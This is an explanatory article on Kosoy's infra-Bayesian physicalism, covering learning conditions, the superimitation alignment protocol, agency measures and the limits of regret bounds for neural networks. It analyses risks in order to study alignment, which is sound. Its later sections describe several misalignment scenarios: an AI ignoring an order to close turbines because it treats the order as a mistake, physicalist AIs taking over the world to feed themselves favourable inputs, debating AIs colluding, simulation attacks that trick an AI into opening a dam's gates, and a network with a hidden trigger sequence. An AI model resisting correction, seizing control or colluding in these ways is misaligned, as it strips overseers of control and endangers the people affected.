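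Two of the problems have since been answered, one by a treatment of quantum mechanics and the other by the conservative transform. These answers don't yet fit together completely, because several of the quantum proofs rely on monotonicity. In April 2025, Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. Filling it would require defining a form of regret that a physicalist agent can keep low, then proving that some agent does so. Kosoy has sketched a candidate for what such an agent should learn, but the sketch does not include a regret bound.

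Physicalist learning theory may not be the next priority. Kosoy's undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists the main focus areas of the research group CORAL as compositional learning, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents. Work on the first two may still help, since Ogren expects both to be relevant to physicalism.

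## The proposed learning condition for physicalist agents

In March 2025, Kosoy proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. It contains a regret bound, ε(Θ, N), which depends on the hypothesis Θ and the longest training time considered, N, and must shrink to zero as N grows. This is the closest the theory has come to a regret bound for such agents. But Kosoy didn't present an algorithm that meets this condition, and nobody appears to have published one since. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published ten days later, still treats the problem as open.

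### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Suppose an AI system will control the gates of a dam. It doesn't know how high the water can rise before the wall fails, and it can't safely find out by trial and error, because a failed dam is a trap. But once the designers supply a model of the river and the wall, finding the best schedule for the gates is a mathematical question, and a computer can test bad schedules on the model without causing a flood. Kosoy's condition therefore leaves physics to a fixed prior, ξ, and requires the agent to learn only about the outputs of programs.

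This builds on an earlier proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* for metacognitive agents, which can act in the outside world and also run any program and observe its output. The agent's beliefs about the world can depend on its beliefs about programs. For example, it might suspect that the river behaves exactly like a certain weather simulation. This hypothesis is short even if the simulation would take a century to run, so the agent can consider it and be uncertain only about what the simulation outputs. In principle, this avoids non-realizability for the outside world, as long as the world is computable. The mathematics remains non-realizable, because no agent can compute the output of every program.

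If running most programs does no lasting harm, a metacognitive agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. It can then plan almost as well as a Bayesian agent with the same prior and unlimited computing power. It might also use what it has learned to improve its own learning algorithm.

Garrabrant induction learns about mathematics too, but from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy expects to be "astronomically inefficient". A metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run, so the dam's controller could simulate floods and ignore most of number theory. Garrabrant induction's guarantees also concern long-run beliefs, whereas Kosoy wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals.

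Leaving physics to the prior weakens the guarantee a regret bound can give. Suppose the prior gives a 0.1% probability to the wall failing at 40 metres, and the extra electricity is worth that risk. The best plan under the prior is then to fill the reservoir to 40 metres. If the wall fails at that height, the agent floods the valley but incurs no regret. Kosoy's objection to relying on Bayes-optimality, that people live in only one universe, applies to everything the agent believes about physics. The designers could instead use a credal set that allows any probability of failure from 0.1% to 5%. The agent would then plan for 5%, but the designers would still have to justify the range.

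### Three modules and two phases

Kosoy divides the agent into three modules:

- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs the programs the Learner requests and reports their outputs.
- The Learner is the training algorithm, and the condition concerns how well it learns.
- The Controller is a general-purpose computer that receives observations from the outside world and chooses actions, using a program that the Learner has written.

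During training, which lasts τ steps, the Learner experiments on the Simulator and writes a program that the Controller then runs during deployment. For the dam, the Learner might start thousands of simulated floods, stop the uninformative ones, and write a program that opens the gates according to the rainfall and the water level. The Learner sees no real rainfall during training, so the program must do any learning from real observations.

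A policy, π, specifies how the Learner responds to everything it has seen in training. A metapolicy, μ, specifies a policy for each possible training time.

### The condition

The agent's loss lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the record, which is the set of computational universes compatible with what has physically happened. It may also depend on the training time. For a metapolicy μ* and a hypothesis Θ about mathematics, the condition is

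Σ L̃_τ(μ*) ≤ Σ [min over π of L_τ(π) + P_τ·ε(Θ, N)],

where both sums run over the training times τ from 0 to N − 1. L_τ(π) is the worst expected loss that Θ and ξ together allow if the Learner follows π at training time τ and has followed μ* at all shorter ones. P_τ is the highest probability they allow for the agent existing. L̃_τ(μ*) is the agent's own loss, with an allowance for randomised choices.

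The condition averages over training times, whereas a bandit bound adds up rounds of play. Suppose N is a million, P_τ is always 1 and ε is 0.01. The agent's loss may then exceed the best possible loss by 0.01 on average. The agent could write a perfect program for 990,000 of the training times and a disastrous one for the other 10,000. An operator who trains the system once, for 800,000 steps, can't tell from the bound which kind of program they have. The operator could limit the expected excess to 0.01 by choosing the training time at random.

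The benchmark for each training time holds fixed the Learner's choices at shorter training times. Kosoy defined it this way to avoid traps in computational time. But if an operator deploys a briefly trained system that destroys the dam, then trains it for longer, the destruction doesn't count as regret for the longer training time. Some of the episodic theorems have the same weakness.

Treating training times separately also affects how the agent handles bets on mathematics. Suppose Omega looks up a digit of π that the agent hasn't calculated. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $1. If it is odd, Omega pays $10, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. An agent that doesn't know the digit does best to commit to paying. Kosoy expects an agent that meets the condition to keep paying if Omega uses a new digit each time, but to eventually refuse if Omega reuses one even digit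 indefinitely, because the agent learns it. Kosoy thinks this arguably reconciles learning with keeping to plans made in advance, though the exact criterion hasn't been worked out yet.

### Why the agent's existence matters

A physicalist agent's hypotheses may allow that it doesn't exist. Under Kosoy's condition, the agent exists if the record rules out at least one policy that the Learner might follow.

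Suppose Θ and ξ give the agent a 0.1% probability of existing. Its choices affect the loss only if it exists, so the worst policy adds at most 0.001 to the expected loss. Without the factor P_τ, an ε of 0.01 would therefore allow any policy. With the factor, the expected loss can exceed the best possible by at most 0.00001. Dividing by the 0.1% probability gives an excess of at most 0.01 in the cases where the agent exists. Kosoy notes that the condition would still make sense without the factor but would be weaker. An operator needs the stronger version because the system they rely on does exist.

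### The allowance for randomness

Efficient learning often requires random choices. To estimate how often a schedule floods the valley, the Learner can simulate randomly chosen years. If it always simulated years ending in 0, Murphy could make the schedule work in those years and fail in the rest.

Random samples are occasionally misleading, and a learner can normally ignore this if the probability is low enough. But a physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs run anywhere in the universe, which may contain many copies of the agent. If ten million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing a disastrous program, the probability that at least one does so is 99.995%. With enough copies, an agent that learns from random samples could therefore have a high loss, however small each copy's chance of being misled.

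Kosoy's solution is to calculate the agent's loss as

L̃_τ(μ*) = min over π of [L_τ(π) + d(π, μ*_τ)],

where μ*_τ is the agent's policy at training time τ, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event during training. A policy that behaves in the same way but never writes the disastrous program is at a distance of one in a million from the actual policy. The agent's calculated loss is therefore at most that policy's loss plus 0.000001.

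The allowance changes nothing for a single copy, because losses lie between 0 and 1, so switching to another policy can't reduce the expected loss by more than the distance it adds. But for ten million copies that train independently, the condition can fail to account for a disaster that is almost certain to happen. An operator can avoid this by training one system and copying the finished program, since the Learner then makes its random choices only once.

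Kosoy defends the allowance with the principle, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, that a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what an agent decides and not on how it decides. On this view, it is unfair to judge an agent by its internal thought process or, in some sense, by the exact probabilities it assigns to its decisions. That seems reasonable in a definition of good decision-making, but a safety case has to count all the harm a system causes, including harm that would be unfair to hold against the agent's decisions.

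### A possible route to an algorithm

One starting point in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is the theory of how to learn automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states that read a string of symbols and give an answer. Efficient algorithms can identify an unknown automaton if they can make two kinds of query. An algorithm can request the automaton's answer to a chosen string, or it can propose a complete automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receive a string on which the two automata give different answers. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states.

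These counterexamples can save the learner many guesses. Suppose the automaton accepts one 40-bit password and rejects everything else. Finding the password by guessing would take far too long, as in the password game. But if the learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything, the counterexample it receives must be the password.

The Simulator can answer queries about chosen strings by running the program, but it can't supply counterexamples directly. The Learner could instead test a proposal on random strings. These tests would almost certainly miss the password, but the proposal would be wrong on fewer than one in a trillion strings. That error rate is good enough for average performance, but not for safety if the one exception is a sensor reading that makes the Controller open every gate.

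Planning might supply more useful counterexamples. The agent would plan with a simplified model of its prior, and if the plan did worse under the full prior than under the model, the discrepancy might show where the model is wrong. The agent would need to sample efficiently from the prior, find good plans for the simplified model, and have some way to turn the poor result into a counterexample. Kosoy presents this as a question for research.

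### What the condition sets aside

Kosoy's condition excludes several ways in which a real system could fail.

| What it sets aside | Kosoy's reason | What a safety case would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of running programs on the Simulator | Learning needs unlimited experiments, which an agent usually couldn't run if side effects counted | Evidence that the experiments themselves do no serious harm |
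| Errors by the Simulator | The Learner has to trust the outputs it receives | Evidence that the Simulator reports outputs correctly, even if someone tries to tamper with it |
| Errors by the Controller | The agent's actions and observations would lose their intended meaning | Evidence that the Controller runs the program as written and that each command moves the right gate |
| Programs that never halt | The Learner can't establish by running a program that it will never halt | A time limit on each claim about what a program will do |

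Engineers already know how to look for many errors in the Simulator and the Controller. They can run the same program on two machines and compare the outputs, or send a command to each gate and see whether it opens.

Side effects, such as a program escaping from the Simulator and attacking other computers, are harder to deal with. Kosoy argues that this is unlikely during training, because the algorithm has no outside observations from which to learn how to attack. During deployment, the condition does count the consequences of the program the Controller runs. Kosoy also suggests giving the agent a way to modify itself to be safer, though this would probably require a carefully designed prior.

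The argument about training may be too optimistic. The prior has to describe the world well enough for planning, so it may include a lot of information about computers. An operator would need separate evidence that the Simulator is isolated. Isolation wouldn't help if a program simulated someone in pain, because the harm would happen inside the Simulator. Kosoy's condition effectively treats the Simulator as the single trusted computer on which Ogren would let an agent take this risk.

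Excluding programs that never halt seems less serious. Kosoy wants ε(Θ, N) to depend on how complicated the hypothesis Θ is and on how much computing Θ implies its most important tests will need. If Θ implies that a program will output 7 within a billion steps, the Learner can run it for a billion steps and check. If Θ implies only that the program will output 7 eventually, no amount of waiting can refute it, and Kosoy's condition allows the Learner unlimited time.

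An operator might want to know that the Controller's program will never open all the gates at once. The condition doesn't require the Learner to discover this, because a search for a case where all the gates open would run forever if there were none. But if the operator asks only about the next 50 years, there are finitely many possible sequences of sensor readings, so the Learner can find the answer in principle, although checking them all could take far too long.

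### Programs that may be running elsewhere

Even without monotonicity, an agent can't learn with confidence that a program isn't running. Suppose an agent has to shut down every copy of a program that simulates someone in pain. If it finds the program on one server, it knows that the program runs, but if it searches 999 buildings and finds nothing, there could still be a copy in the next one. The agent could finish the search if it had a complete list of buildings, but a physicalist hypothesis concerns the whole universe, and the program could be running on a computer nobody knows about or in a form the agent doesn't recognise.

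Kosoy thinks this limits the guarantees that can hold for each hypothesis separately. To have low regret, the agent must do nearly as well as someone who knows whether another copy exists. If there is no other copy, further searching is wasted effort, but if there is one, giving up leaves it running. The agent could limit the wasted effort by searching less and less often, as a bandit learner does when it explores. But if there is no limit to how many places a copy could be in, no deadline for finding it works for all of them, so a bound that covered every possible location would have to allow the copy to run for an arbitrarily long time.

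The agent may still consider a hidden copy very unlikely because its prior favours simpler worlds, but this confidence does not come from anything it has learned. Similarly, an operator who claims that no copy of an AI system is running outside its data centre can use network logs and hardware inventories to rule out many possible locations, but has to defend an assumption about the rest.

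## Physicalist superimitation: the alignment guarantee the theory is meant to yield

The learning condition compares an agent's loss with the best possible loss, but someone still has to supply a loss function that reflects what people want. Kosoy's proposal for this is physicalist superimitation, a protocol in which the AI finds its user among the programs that the universe runs, works out what the user values, and pursues it more effectively than the user could. Kosoy called the first version, from 2022, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), and now uses the name Computational Superimitation.

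The protocol is still an informal outline. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents it as one fairly concrete way the theory might lead to a full solution, and bases the case for the research mainly on other grounds. The protocol appeals to Kosoy because it might keep hostile agents out of the AI's model of the world without restricting what the AI may know or do.

### The protocol

Suppose an engineer switches on an AI system in the control room of a dam. For every hypothesis in its prior, the AI does the following:

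1. It finds all the agents in the universe that the hypothesis describes.
2. It identifies which of them is the user. If there is no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis.
3. It infers the user's utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the user values it.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. Within each hypothesis, it counts the utility of that hypothesis's user.

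For the first step, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, supplied the bridge transform, which derives the programs that run under a given hypothesis. A separate measure of agency then picks out the programs that are agents. A program defines an output for every input, so it covers what an engineer would do in a flood that never happens, which a camera can't show. Direct observation also leaves it unclear whether the engineer's outputs begin with muscle movements, nerve signals or an inner monologue. If the AI learned about the engineer through sensors on the muscles, it might learn to serve whatever sends signals through those sensors.

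The AI identifies the user by looking for an agent in close causal contact with it. The engineer reads everything the AI prints, and the AI sees much of what the engineer does, so each affects the other within seconds. No other agent interacts this closely with the AI in its first moments. Kosoy has suggested measuring the AI's influence on each agent by imagining that the AI acts at random, then calculating how much information about those actions reaches the agent's observations. The same test in reverse measures the agent's influence on the AI.

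Causal contact also shows when the AI began to influence the engineer. The protocol uses the values the engineer had before that point, so the AI gains nothing by drugging the engineer into enjoying floods.

An optional stage lets the possible users under different hypotheses trade. Kosoy explained this idea, called acausal bargaining, to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. One person likes apples but lives in a universe poor for growing them, and someone in another universe likes bananas. Suppose each universe can produce either one unit of its resident's favourite fruit or three units of the other person's. The simple protocol grows apples for the apple-lover and bananas for the banana-lover. If each cares about their fruit wherever it grows, and gives the other's universe a probability above 25%, both expect to do better if each universe grows the other person's fruit.

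The AI therefore must infer each possible user's beliefs as well as their values. It then applies Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. The no-deal outcome is the policy from the simple protocol, so no possible user expects to do worse than under that policy.

These steps define what the AI should optimise. Kosoy hopes a feasible algorithm can approximate the result without examining every hypothesis, but doesn't yet know what that algorithm would look like.

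### Measuring agency

The agency measure has to recognise an agent without knowing its goals in advance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines the agency of a policy π as

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

U is a possible utility function, and M is a universal computer that determines the agent's prior by making some hypotheses shorter to describe than others. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility under U and M as π does. A policy therefore scores highly if it pursues some goal so well that matching its performance takes a much longer program than describing the goal and the prior.

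Suppose it takes 2,000 bits to describe the goal of winning at chess together with a suitable prior, and 50,000 bits to write a program that plays as well as a certain master. The master's agency is then at least 48,000 bits. A rock achieves the goal of staying where it is, but a trivial program can do the same, so this goal gives the rock a score of about zero.

The subtraction answers a standard objection to inferring goals from behaviour, which is that any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to conclude that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. But a goal that only restates the behaviour takes about as many bits to describe as the behaviour itself, so it adds nothing to the score.

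A reader of the agenda pointed out a more serious problem, which explicit search causes. A program that searches every possible game of chess to the end plays perfectly, and might take only 3,000 bits, including the description of the goal. The master's score for the chess goal is then at most 1,000. In general, a short program can pursue almost any goal if it has unlimited time, so a strong agent may score low. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version of the measure as a toy model. A realistic version would have to account for computing time, which would rule out a chess program that needs longer than the age of the universe to move.

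Even for the toy model, most of the interesting questions are open.

| Question about the agency measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Is a policy's score at most about the length of its shortest program? | Yes |
| Does the choice of reference computer change the score by more than a constant? | No |
| If a program makes random choices, is the average score of the resulting policies at most about the program's length? | Conjectured |
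| Can a machine with n internal states have a score proportional to n? | Open |
| Do two similar definitions, based on the chance that a random policy does as well, give the same score up to a constant? | Open |
| Does an ideal agent's policy determine its utility function, apart from scale and small local changes? | Refuted as first stated |

The conjecture about random choices matters because random behaviour takes a long program to reproduce, and the measure shouldn't count that length as agency. Kosoy expects most random policies not to be agentic.

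The refuted conjecture bears more directly on the protocol's purpose. Kosoy had proposed that if one policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the functions must agree near every possible history, up to a change of scale and starting point. A reader asked about changes to the utility function in places the agent never visits. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was "obviously false", since the second utility function could be zero everywhere after an action the agent never takes. The agent would still avoid that action, so its behavior would be the same. Kosoy suggested repairs, but none has a proof yet.

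This is a problem for an AI that is supposed to do things its user can't. Suppose the engineer has never diverted the river into the next valley, and two utility functions differ only in how they value what happens after that. The engineer's behaviour fits both, but the AI may be able to divert the river, so it has to know which is right. The penalty for complexity may favour the more natural utility function, though nobody has shown that it reliably does.

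Learning from the user is also in tension with improving on the user. Kosoy expects accurate inference only when the user's agency is very high, but a perfect agent leaves no room for improvement. With a less capable user, errors in the inferred values could cancel the benefits of better planning. Kosoy proposes giving the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on better inference. Extra sensors and actuators would help, but a faster computer is more promising because it lets the AI run calculations that the user can't.

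### The target theorem

An AI is approximately aligned, in Kosoy's proposed sense, when it approximately maximises

E[U_usr], with the expectation taken under Θ_usr,

where U_usr is the user's utility function and Θ_usr is the user's beliefs. Kosoy calls this Criterion A.

An AI that starts from the engineer's beliefs can improve on them by updating on evidence that the engineer hasn't seen. If the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the wall will fail at 40 metres, and the AI then reads a thousand strain gauges, the AI can plan with a much better estimate. Someone deciding whether to switch on the AI would rationally choose one that works this way. The criterion doesn't protect against a mistaken belief that the available evidence fails to correct.

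Kosoy divides the criterion into axiological alignment, which concerns values, and epistemic alignment, which concerns beliefs. Axiological alignment is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. Epistemic alignment implies inner alignment, which requires that training doesn't produce a model containing an agent with hostile goals.

The argument about values depends on a successful agency measure and on what kind of agent a person is. If people are physicalist agents, whose values concern which programs run, the AI can adopt their utility functions directly. The monotonicity principle made it hard to believe that people are such agents, until the conservative bridge transform removed the principle.

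People may instead be Cartesian agents, who value their own experiences and think of themselves as separate from the world. The designers could then translate the user's values into statements about programs, or build what Kosoy calls a transcartesian agent, which gives the user's viewpoint a privileged place in its hypotheses. Kosoy has formally sketched such an agent but has not proved that it would be aligned.

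### Simulated worlds and the agreement conjecture

The argument about beliefs must address an attack that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described. Suppose two hypotheses fit everything the dam's AI has seen in 1,000 days. Under one, the dam is ordinary. Under the other, a civilisation in a different universe is simulating the dam, and on day 1,001 it will start rewarding the AI for opening every gate. If the AI considers the simulation much more probable, it will open the gates of the real dam. The attack is called acausal because the simulators never act on the dam and rely entirely on the AI's reasoning about them.

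Cartesian agents are especially vulnerable to the simulation attack because of their bridge rules, and the attack also makes them disagree with each other. If Alice is powerful and Bob is not, simulators have much more reason to target Alice, so she gives more credence than Bob does to being in a simulation. Even if both believe they are in simulations, each may believe in a different one, built for them.

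Kosoy's physicalist agreement conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose again that simulators target Alice, who can see Bob clearly. To fool her, they have to simulate Bob as well. Bob expects to find himself wherever his program runs, so he thinks he might be in this simulation even though it was built for Alice. Alice and Bob should therefore give similar credence to being in it.

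If Alice is the AI and Bob is the engineer, a simulation that convinces the AI should also convince the engineer. That simulation would contain the engineer's program, so the AI would still find the right user and pursue the right values. A hostile hypothesis could then influence the AI only if the engineer would have believed it too.

Several parts of this argument need work. The simulators might fool the AI with a crude imitation of the engineer that the real engineer wouldn't recognise. Kosoy doubts that an imitation could be both crude and convincing, but suggests that the agent detector could accept low-fidelity versions of the user if necessary. This may be risky because a crude copy of the engineer could have different values.

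The priors also have to be similar enough. If two priors differ by 100 bits in how they weigh a pair of hypotheses, the initial odds differ by a factor of 2^100. Enough evidence can overcome this difference, unless collecting that evidence would mean entering a trap. Kosoy accepts that the difference matters in that case, "but perhaps not critically", and suggests that the protocol may have to make more use of the user's inferred prior.

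Under an early statement of the conjecture, the two agents might also need similar utility functions. This would make the argument circular, because the AI is supposed to acquire the user's values through the protocol. Kosoy noted that the theorem might then be a useless tautology, unless there is a way to resolve the circularity. It is also unclear what the agents would agree on, since infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general rule for updating beliefs. Kosoy therefore expects to define agreement through the agents' behaviour.

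If the AI and the engineer would both believe the same false simulation hypothesis, their agreement would be enough for Criterion A, so the AI could open the gates, endanger the people below the dam, and still count as aligned. A safety case would also need evidence that such beliefs are unlikely, and nobody has proved a bound on the advantage that simulation hypotheses keep under physicalism.

### From a regret bound to the target

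*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives reasons to think that a proof of Criterion A may be possible, without writing one out. The last step could be short. For any policy π, let V(π) be its expected utility according to the user's own values and beliefs. Let W(π) be the figure the AI arrives at, using the values it has inferred and its own beliefs. Suppose that V and W never differ by more than δ, and that a regret bound keeps the AI's policy within ε of the highest possible W. Then

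V(the AI's policy) ≥ max V − ε − 2δ.

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, the AI comes within 0.05 of the best policy by the user's own standards.

Learning theory can supply ε, but δ depends on the AI finding the right user, the right values and compatible beliefs. The δ bound must also hold for every policy, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose W is accurate to within 0.02 for every plan except draining the reservoir, where W is 0.95 and the engineer's own rating would be 0.05. If no other plan reaches 0.9, the AI drains the reservoir, and a smaller ε only makes it more certain to do so.

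The table sets out what the full argument needs.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A learner has low regret in a bandit or a repeated episode | Proved for several classes |
| A physicalist learner has low regret on the protocol's objective | Not proved; Kosoy has defined a learning condition, but no known algorithm meets it |
| Each hypothesis determines which programs may be running | Proved for finite sets |
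| The agency measure separates agents from other programs | Formal only as a toy model; key properties conjectured |
| The true hypothesis contains exactly one user, and it is the right person | Not yet formal |
| The user's program determines the user's values closely enough | First uniqueness conjecture refuted; repaired versions open |
| The AI can serve those values better than the user can | Not yet formal |
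| The AI's beliefs come to agree with the user's | Conjectured informally |
| Small errors in the earlier steps give a small loss for the user | Follows from the inequality above, if the errors are small for every policy |

The missing regret bound matters for safety as well as performance. A reader asked Kosoy whether a hostile agent could arise in the procedure that updates the AI's hypotheses, where a filter on hypotheses wouldn't find it. Kosoy replied that the AI would run an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability. The protocol therefore can't simply be added to any powerful learner, because much of the argument about beliefs doesn't apply to a learner without such a guarantee.

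Kosoy plans to turn the informal protocol into a toy model with rigorous but completely unrealistic assumptions, then make the assumptions gradually more realistic. The last theoretical stage is a model that people could conceivably implement if all other AI development stopped and they had 100 years to do it. The protocol was at the informal stage in 2023, and no rigorous model of the whole protocol appears to have followed. Kosoy still hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligent AI on this basis, but only after much more theory and extensive validation of the assumptions.

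### Whether people have utility functions

Many readers object that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions. Kosoy answers that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. The assumption can be useful without being exactly true. The sun has no exact centre of mass, since it's unclear which particles belong to it, but astronomers use the concept without difficulty.

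This shows that the objection is a problem for every approach to alignment, but not that the agency measure would find the values people have in mind. If the engineer smokes every day but wants to stop, a measure based only on actions might assign them a preference for smoking. Kosoy points out that people often change their irrational behaviour once they recognise it, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't express what they fundamentally want. The protocol could use this, because it has access to the engineer's program and might treat some of the engineer's thoughts as actions too. But no version of the measure yet specifies how much weight to give the wish to stop relative to the daily smoking.

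Some people may be better described as several agents with different goals, or as one agent whose goals change over time. Kosoy prefers to develop the single-agent model first and extend it if it proves inadequate. That order makes sense for research, but an operator couldn't rely on the simple model until someone had checked it against real people.

### Whether the AI finds the right user

Because the AI discards hypotheses with more than one user, identifying the user depends on who qualifies as one. If two engineers share the control room and both qualify, the AI discards the true hypothesis and plans with false ones. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and ensure the room contains no other agents. They would also need to extend the protocol to groups, since a dam affects many people besides its engineer.

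An AI might also try to create a new user who is easier to please. The 2022 version therefore considered only precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. To test whether an engineer is a precursor, we suppose that the engineer had acted differently and check whether the AI's program would still run. But if the engineer builds the AI by hypothesis, supposing otherwise produces a contradiction, and the test gives no result. Kosoy proposed applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open.

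Simulators could try to take the user's place by interacting more closely with the AI. Kosoy replies that a simulation has to match everything the AI sees, including the engineer's responses, so the simulators can't weaken the interaction between the engineer and the AI. As Kosoy had noted earlier, they might still arrange for one of their own agents to qualify as the user. If the real engineer also qualifies, the AI discards the hypothesis. The defence therefore depends on a threshold for qualifying that the engineer always meets, and nobody has yet defined one.

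### Whether the AI would accept correction

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Criterion A doesn't require this, and Kosoy listed "inherent 'incorrigibility'" among the protocol's weaknesses in 2022. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the engineer and the engineer's values, it defers only as far as those values recommend. Suppose it has wrongly concluded that the engineer cares only about electricity. An order to close the turbines is some evidence against this, but a sufficiently confident AI may treat the order as a mistake and keep the turbines running.

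Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that would be hard to define, let alone implement, and is fairly pessimistic about approaches that rely on it. Good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger by revealing a wrong inference before the AI acts on it. Kosoy also thinks weaker safeguards may be feasible, such as the Hippocratic principle, which is meant to keep an AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance.

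Physicalism may make other safeguards less effective. Kosoy gives three examples of protocols that don't learn the user's values and become much more dangerous with physicalist agents:

- Designers may try to prevent long-term plans by making an AI care mostly about the near future. But a physicalist agent cares which inputs its program receives, and it doesn't matter when the program runs. It could take over the world first, then run its own program on short, pleasant inputs.
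- An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could take over and run itself on inputs that show its forecasts coming true.
- Two AIs that debate each other are supposed to have opposite goals. Under the monotonicity principle this is impossible unless both are indifferent to everything, so they could cooperate to take over and run each program on the input "I won the debate".

The debate example relies on monotonicity, so the conservative transform may restore genuine opposition between the debaters. The other two examples rely mainly on an agent that wants its program to receive favourable inputs, wherever and whenever it receives them, and a new transform doesn't obviously change this.

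Kosoy concluded that adopting physicalism to defeat simulation attacks would do more harm than good for most protocols, and that designers who adopt it also need something like superimitation. An operator would then depend on the AI having inferred the user's values correctly, and would have less chance of stopping it if it got them wrong.

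## Why the bounds do not carry over to models trained by gradient descent

Physicalist superimitation needs a learner with a proven regret bound, and no infra-Bayesian bound covers the large neural networks behind today's leading AI systems. Developers train these networks by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures how far a network's output is from the desired one and slightly changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the error.

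### How closely a network would have to copy the algorithm

The proof of a regret bound follows the steps of a particular algorithm. The proof for UCB, for example, relies on UCB always pulling the arm with the highest score. A trained network has no such score unless training produces weights that compute one. The network may still have low regret, but somebody has to show this, either directly or by showing that the network behaves like an algorithm with a proven bound.

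A network that closely copies an algorithm with a proven regret bound still has a bound, but a weaker one. Call the algorithm A, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that in each round, whatever has happened so far, the network makes a different choice from A with probability at most δ. By round t, the chance of at least one different choice is at most δt. A single different choice may lead to a history that A would never have produced, where A's bound guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the network earns 0 from then on while A would have earned 1 per round, which adds up to about δT²/2 of extra regret over T rounds.

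UCB is less sensitive to stray pulls. Each one loses at most 1 unit of reward and gives UCB more information about that arm, so the extra regret is at most about δT. The table shows how large δ can be if the extra regret must stay below 1% of the maximum reward.

| Rounds | Extra regret allowed | Largest δ for an arbitrary algorithm | Largest δ for UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 |
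| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 |

A 99% match with UCB seems achievable, but the match has to hold for every history. If each pull pays a coin or nothing, the first 100 rounds have about 10³⁰ possible payout sequences, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

Tests do support a weaker claim. If a network passes in all of 10,000 randomly chosen environments, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.03% of environments chosen the same way. This may be enough for a delivery company whose offices resemble the test offices. But a regret bound has to hold for the worst hypothesis and, in a robust bandit, for the worst adversary.

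Suppose a network copies UCB, but switches to always pulling the worse arm if the first 40 payouts match one particular sequence. If the payouts are fair coin tosses, the sequence appears in about one test in 1.1 trillion. But an adversary who knows the sequence can produce it every time if the credal sets allow any payout. Ordinary training probably wouldn't create such a network, though someone could create one deliberately.

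### What counts as the learner

Proving a regret bound for a trained model first requires defining the learner, which could be the training process, the finished model with its weights frozen, or the way a frozen model adapts to what it has seen during a task.

If the learner is the training process, regret measures what the system loses while its weights are still changing. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy explained that gradient descent has a good theory for convex losses, where every path downhill leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and nobody fully understands why gradient descent usually finds good weights anyway. It can't always find them, because no efficient algorithm can learn certain problems, even though some setting of the network's weights would solve them exactly.

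A bound on the training process would also stop applying when the developer stops training, so it better suits a system that keeps learning in use, like the one in the safety case sketch based on debate.

A frozen model with no memory can't learn. Suppose a developer trains a controller in buildings where arm A is better, and an operator installs it in one where arm B is better by 0.1 per round. If the controller keeps choosing arm A, it loses 100,000 over a million rounds and would go on losing at the same rate. Such a model's performance depends on generalisation, or how well its behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

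Kosoy's main doubt about language models is that it is extremely unclear whether they can generalise far beyond their training data without losing whatever alignment they had. They would have to generalise this far to protect people from dangerous AI systems, because that would require modelling the world and planning better than people can, and text written by people contains no examples of this.

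A model with frozen weights can still adapt if its input includes a record of the task so far, which for a language model is the text in its context. In a bandit task, for example, a run of low rewards from arm A may lead it to try arm B. Such a model is a rule that turns histories into actions, and regret bounds describe rules of this kind.

Training selects for good average performance, which implies little about the worst case. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 bandit problems, each equally often, until its average regret is 10. If regret is never negative, the model's regret on any one problem could still be as high as 10,000. With the maximin benchmark, regret can be negative, so the average is even less informative about the worst case. The model's regret could be −10 on 999 of the problems and 19,990 on the last. Regret may be higher still on problems outside the training set.

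The context may also be too short for a bound to be useful. Appel and Kosoy's bound for the office robot rules out nothing for the first 40 million steps. A context of a million tokens (small pieces of text) could hold at most a fortieth of those steps, even if each step took only one token.

A real product may combine all of these. A developer might train a model and freeze its weights, let it adapt during each task, and then train a new version on the results. If the new version behaves differently, evidence about how the old one adapted may no longer apply.

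### Limits that apply to every learner

Lower bounds do apply to trained networks, because they hold however the learner works. Suppose a company claims that its network's regret never exceeds 100 over a million rounds of a two-armed bandit, whatever the payout distributions. With rewards between −1 and +1, every policy has a regret of at least 141 on some distributions, so a reviewer can tell that the claim is false without examining the network.

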